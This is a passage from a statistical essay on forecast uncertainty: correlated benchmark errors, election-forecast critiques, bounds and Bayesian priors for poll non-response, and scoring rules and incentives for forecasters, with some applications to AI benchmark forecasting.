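Readers can replace any figures in this table that they doubt. Someone who thinks progress has become twice as hard to predict can change 10 to 20 and recalculate the total.

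### Forecasting several results at once

Suppose the analyst forecasts a score of 70% on each of three such benchmarks and wants to know the chance that all three scores exceed 80%. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10.2 points, each score has a 16% chance of exceeding 80%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.4%, which would be correct only if the errors were independent.

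If general progress drives all three scores, a simulation should draw one shared shock and add it to all of them. In the model by Cai and colleagues, one draw of a model family's hidden abilities similarly moves all its benchmark scores. Suppose the extrapolation error has a standard deviation of 10 points, made up of a shared part with a standard deviation of 8 and a separate part for each benchmark with a standard deviation of 6. In each of 10,000 simulated futures, the analyst draws the shared shock once, then a separate error and sampling noise for each benchmark. All three scores exceed 80% in about 4.8% of the futures, eleven times as often as under independence. The chance that at least one does falls from 42% to 31%.

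Conditional forecasts are a good way to check the size of the shared shock. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) applied this check to FiveThirtyEight's 2020 presidential forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 30% chance of losing the election even if he won California. Since he could hardly win such a Democratic state without a national landslide, they concluded that the forecast's errors were too weakly correlated across states.

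Gelman and colleagues also noted that FiveThirtyEight's 95% interval for Joe Biden's share in Florida, from 42% to 60%, was implausibly wide. Too low a correlation between state errors could explain this. If the errors are nearly independent, they cancel in the national total, so a reasonably wide national interval requires state intervals that are too wide. Two of them worked on The Economist's competing forecast, so they were not neutral judges. But they had also found too low a correlation in their own model, after it gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. Corrections that included raising the correlation reduced this to 98%.

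In the benchmark example, learning that one score was 20 points above its forecast should raise the forecasts for the other two by about 12 points. If they barely move, the shared shock is too small. Wide tails belong mainly on the shared shock, because adding them to each benchmark's separate error can cause this problem by making the most extreme results seem unrelated.

A forecast of the difference between two scores needs its own interval, because readers cannot work it out from the intervals for the two scores. Suppose two developers' models will take the same test, with forecasts of 75% and 65% and the same shared and separate errors as before. The shared error cancels out of the lead. The two separate errors remain, and comparing the models question by question leaves about 2 points of sampling error, so the lead has a standard deviation of 8.7 points. An analyst who treated the two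 forecasts as independent would get 14.4. The model with the lower forecast has a 13% chance of finishing ahead by the first calculation and 24% by the second. If there are enough past forecasts of such leads, the analyst should measure how far they missed.

### Errors without a track record

Statisticians disagree about what to report when there are no comparable past forecasts or when there is reason to think that the old errors no longer apply.

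*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) proposes bounds that assume as little as possible. Its main example is a New York Times and Siena College poll of the 2024 presidential race. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who chose Trump or Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points.

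The poll contains no direct information about the other 98.6% of voters. If all of them preferred Biden, Trump's true share would be 0.8%, and if all of them preferred Trump, it would be 99.4%. Dominitz and Manski report the midpoint of this range, 50.1%, because it has the smallest possible worst-case error. Their total margin of error is the square root of the largest mean squared error that the assumptions allow. For a response rate *r*, *N* respondents, and a share of non-respondents supporting the candidate somewhere between λ₀ and λ₁, it is

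½ × √[*r*²/*N* + (1 − *r*)²(λ₁ − λ₀)²]

Only the first term shrinks as the number of respondents grows. With no assumption about non-respondents, λ₀ is 0 and λ₁ is 1, and the total margin of error is 49.3 points.

Stronger assumptions reduce it. A pollster might assume that Trump's support among non-respondents is between 30% and 70%, or that it is up to 10 points lower than among respondents because supporters of the trailing candidate are less willing to answer. The table compares these bounds with two other methods applied to the same poll. The last column gives the worst-case error for the bounds and a typical error for the other methods.

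| Method | Assumption about the poll | Estimate for Trump | Root mean square error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual calculation | Non-respondents vote like respondents | 54.4% | 1.3 |
| Historical factor of two | The poll errs as much as past polls | 54.4% | 2.6 |
| Bounds | None about non-respondents | 50.1% | 49.3 |
| Bounds | Trump has 30–70% of non-respondents | 50.1% | 19.7 |
| Bounds | Trump does up to 10 points worse among non-respondents | 49.5% | 5.1 |
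| Bayesian prior | The same range, with every value equally likely | 49.5% | 3.1 |

Dominitz and Manski do not multiply their total margin of error by 1.96, so it is not a 95% interval. Their 5.1 is therefore comparable to 1.3, not to the conventional margin of 2.5.

Bounds work best when little information is missing. Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 questions and gets 70% of them right, but connection failures prevent it from answering the other 50. Its score on the whole test must lie between 63% and 73%. The midpoint is 68%, and the total margin of error is 5.4 points, with no assumption about why the connections failed. When 98.6% of the information is missing, the same method gives bounds so wide that they are almost useless. It also leaves out the historical record, in which polls with low response rates have typically missed by a few points, so an error of 49 points is very implausible.

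Dominitz and Manski object to the usual way of using that record, which treats past polls as random draws from a hypothetical population of polls. They note that this idea has long been controversial. Their objection is reasonable if people's reasons for not responding have changed. It is a less convincing reason to ignore past errors entirely, since the narrower bounds in the table also rely on experience.

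A Bayesian prior assigns probabilities to the values of the bias inside the bounds, so it can give the chance that a candidate leads, which bounds alone cannot. If every value from 0 to 10 points is equally likely, Trump has about a 45% chance of leading. A prior is most useful when experts know something about the likely size and direction of a bias but have too few past cases to measure it.

The drawback is that more data of the same kind cannot correct a bad prior. If the analyst instead allows a difference of up to 20 points, the estimate falls to 44.6% and Trump's chance of leading to about 23%. The analyst cannot use the 1,532 interviews to choose between the two priors, and a million interviews with the same response pattern wouldn't help.

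A reader can multiply the usual margin by a fixed historical inflation factor, such as the factor of about two that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found for election polls. This is easy to do when the reader has only a published margin and the new poll is similar in size and method to the polls used to estimate the factor.

As with polls, the factor becomes inaccurate when the sample size changes. In the benchmark example, the total error is five times the sampling error with 500 questions. With 5,000 questions, multiplying by five would give a total error of 3.2 points instead of the true 10.0, and the resulting 95% interval would cover only 47% of outcomes. With 50 questions, it would give 32 points instead of about 12. A reader of the *Survey Statistics* post on total error pointed out that small, carefully designed surveys often have less total error than huge ones with weaker methods, so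 the factor can rank surveys in the wrong order. Carrying over the extra variance instead avoids the problem with sample size, but that variance can also go out of date. Another reader described research on 6,375 polls of Senate elections from 1990 to 2022, which found that errors tended to become smaller but more uniform.

Analysts can also run several reasonable models and report the range of results. This works well when one identifiable choice has a large effect. For example, METR published different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol under different rules for handling cheating. Analysts don't have to decide how likely each rule is to be right, and readers can choose the figure that fits their purpose.

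A range across models has no stated probability of containing the outcome, and its width depends on whether extreme models are included. The models may also share an error, as the three closely matching forecasts for Cybench did. The range is therefore best used to supplement an interval based on past forecast errors.

### Is the added width arbitrary?

The 10 points added for extrapolation error are a rough estimate, but leaving them out assumes that this error is zero, which is inconsistent with the past misses. Assuming normal errors, the eight misses in the example give a 95% interval for the true typical error of about 7 to 20 points. Even the lower end is more than three times the sampling error.

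Analysts must still judge which past forecasts are comparable. An analyst could leave out the two largest misses by calling those years exceptional, which would reduce the root mean square from 10.2 to 8.3. This judgment is harder to abuse if analysts choose the rule for including misses before calculating the interval and publish the full list of misses.

The objection is stronger for errors that have no past record. In the Times poll, changing the assumption about non-respondents moved the total margin of error from 49.3 to 5.1 points, and it was impossible to tell from the data which assumption was right. An analyst in that position should publish the results under several assumptions.

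The extreme ends of an interval are hard to check against past elections. Gelman and colleagues note that a correct 95% interval for presidential elections should fail only about once in 80 years, so a backtest on ten elections cannot test it. Even with ten independent events, forecasts of 70% would be consistent with success rates from 50% to 90%. That is a good reason to publish an 80% interval alongside the 95% one, because misses of the 80% interval should occur four times as often and allow an earlier check.

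### Making decisions with a wide interval

Even an interval as wide as 46% to 94% can be useful. Many decisions depend on the chance of crossing a threshold, and the estimated chance can be very different with a wide interval than with a narrow one.

Suppose a developer needs stronger security before its model scores above 80% on a test of hacking ability. The forecast is 70%. Preparing now costs $1 million, while being unprepared would cost $20 million, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of exceeding 80% is more than 5%. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that chance appears to be less than one in a million, and the developer would wait. With the full standard deviation of 10.2 points, the chance is about one in six, and the expected loss from waiting is more than $3 million.

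The interval also shows what further information would be worth getting. Another 500 questions would hardly help this developer. Forecasting again three months before the test could help much more, since the error would be about half as large if it grows with the square root of time.

Some decisions need more precision than the evidence allows. If one plan is best at 70% and another at 75%, you cannot use this forecast to choose between them, and a narrower interval that ignored most of the error would only hide the imprecision.

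Probabilities calculated from such forecasts should be rounded. Gelman and colleagues calculated that lowering Biden's expected vote share from 54% to 53.5% would reduce his chance of winning from about 87% to 82%. They considered even the last whole percentage point of such a probability uninformative. In the security example, raising the forecast by one point changes the chance of exceeding 80% from 16% to 19%, so "about one in six" is precise enough.

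### Incentives to state too much or too little uncertainty

Forecasters who know how to calculate a good interval may still have reasons to publish a different one. Gelman and colleagues compare some forecasters to a car mechanic, who may lose a job by admitting to being unsure when a less honest competitor confidently names a fault. Boldness can also help a forecaster whose prediction turns out badly wrong. Less than a month before the 2016 election, the cartoonist Scott Adams gave Trump a 98% chance of winning in a landslide. Trump won, but with fewer votes than his opponent, and Adams later reported triumphantly that his Twitter following had reached 100,000.

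Some forecasters lose more from being bold and wrong than they gain from being bold and right. They have an incentive to publish a "50%" interval that covers 70% of outcomes, because people count each outcome inside it as a success. If errors are normally distributed, such an interval must be about 1.5 times as wide as a true 50% interval. FiveThirtyEight's founder, Nate Silver, described his choices for the 2020 forecast as fairly conservative. In the site's earlier political forecasts, events given a 20% chance happened about 14% of the time, and those given an 80% chance happened about 88% of the time. These rates are consistent with deliberate caution, though Gelman and colleagues warn that the record covers only a few election years.

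According to economic research, forecasters who want to protect a reputation for accuracy move their forecasts towards the consensus. In a contest that rewards only the best forecast, they exaggerate their private information, because a forecast close to everyone else's is unlikely to win outright. The spread of a panel's forecasts therefore depends partly on how its members are rewarded, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of error.

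Scoring rules can reduce these incentives. The interval score for an 80% interval is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. In the benchmark example, with normal errors, an interval based only on sampling error would average about 63. The correct 80% interval would average 36, and one twice as wide would average 53. A forecaster who wants the best average score should therefore report the correct width. The rule is less effective when there are only a few outcomes, or when the only prize is for first place, because an overconfident forecaster may then win by luck.
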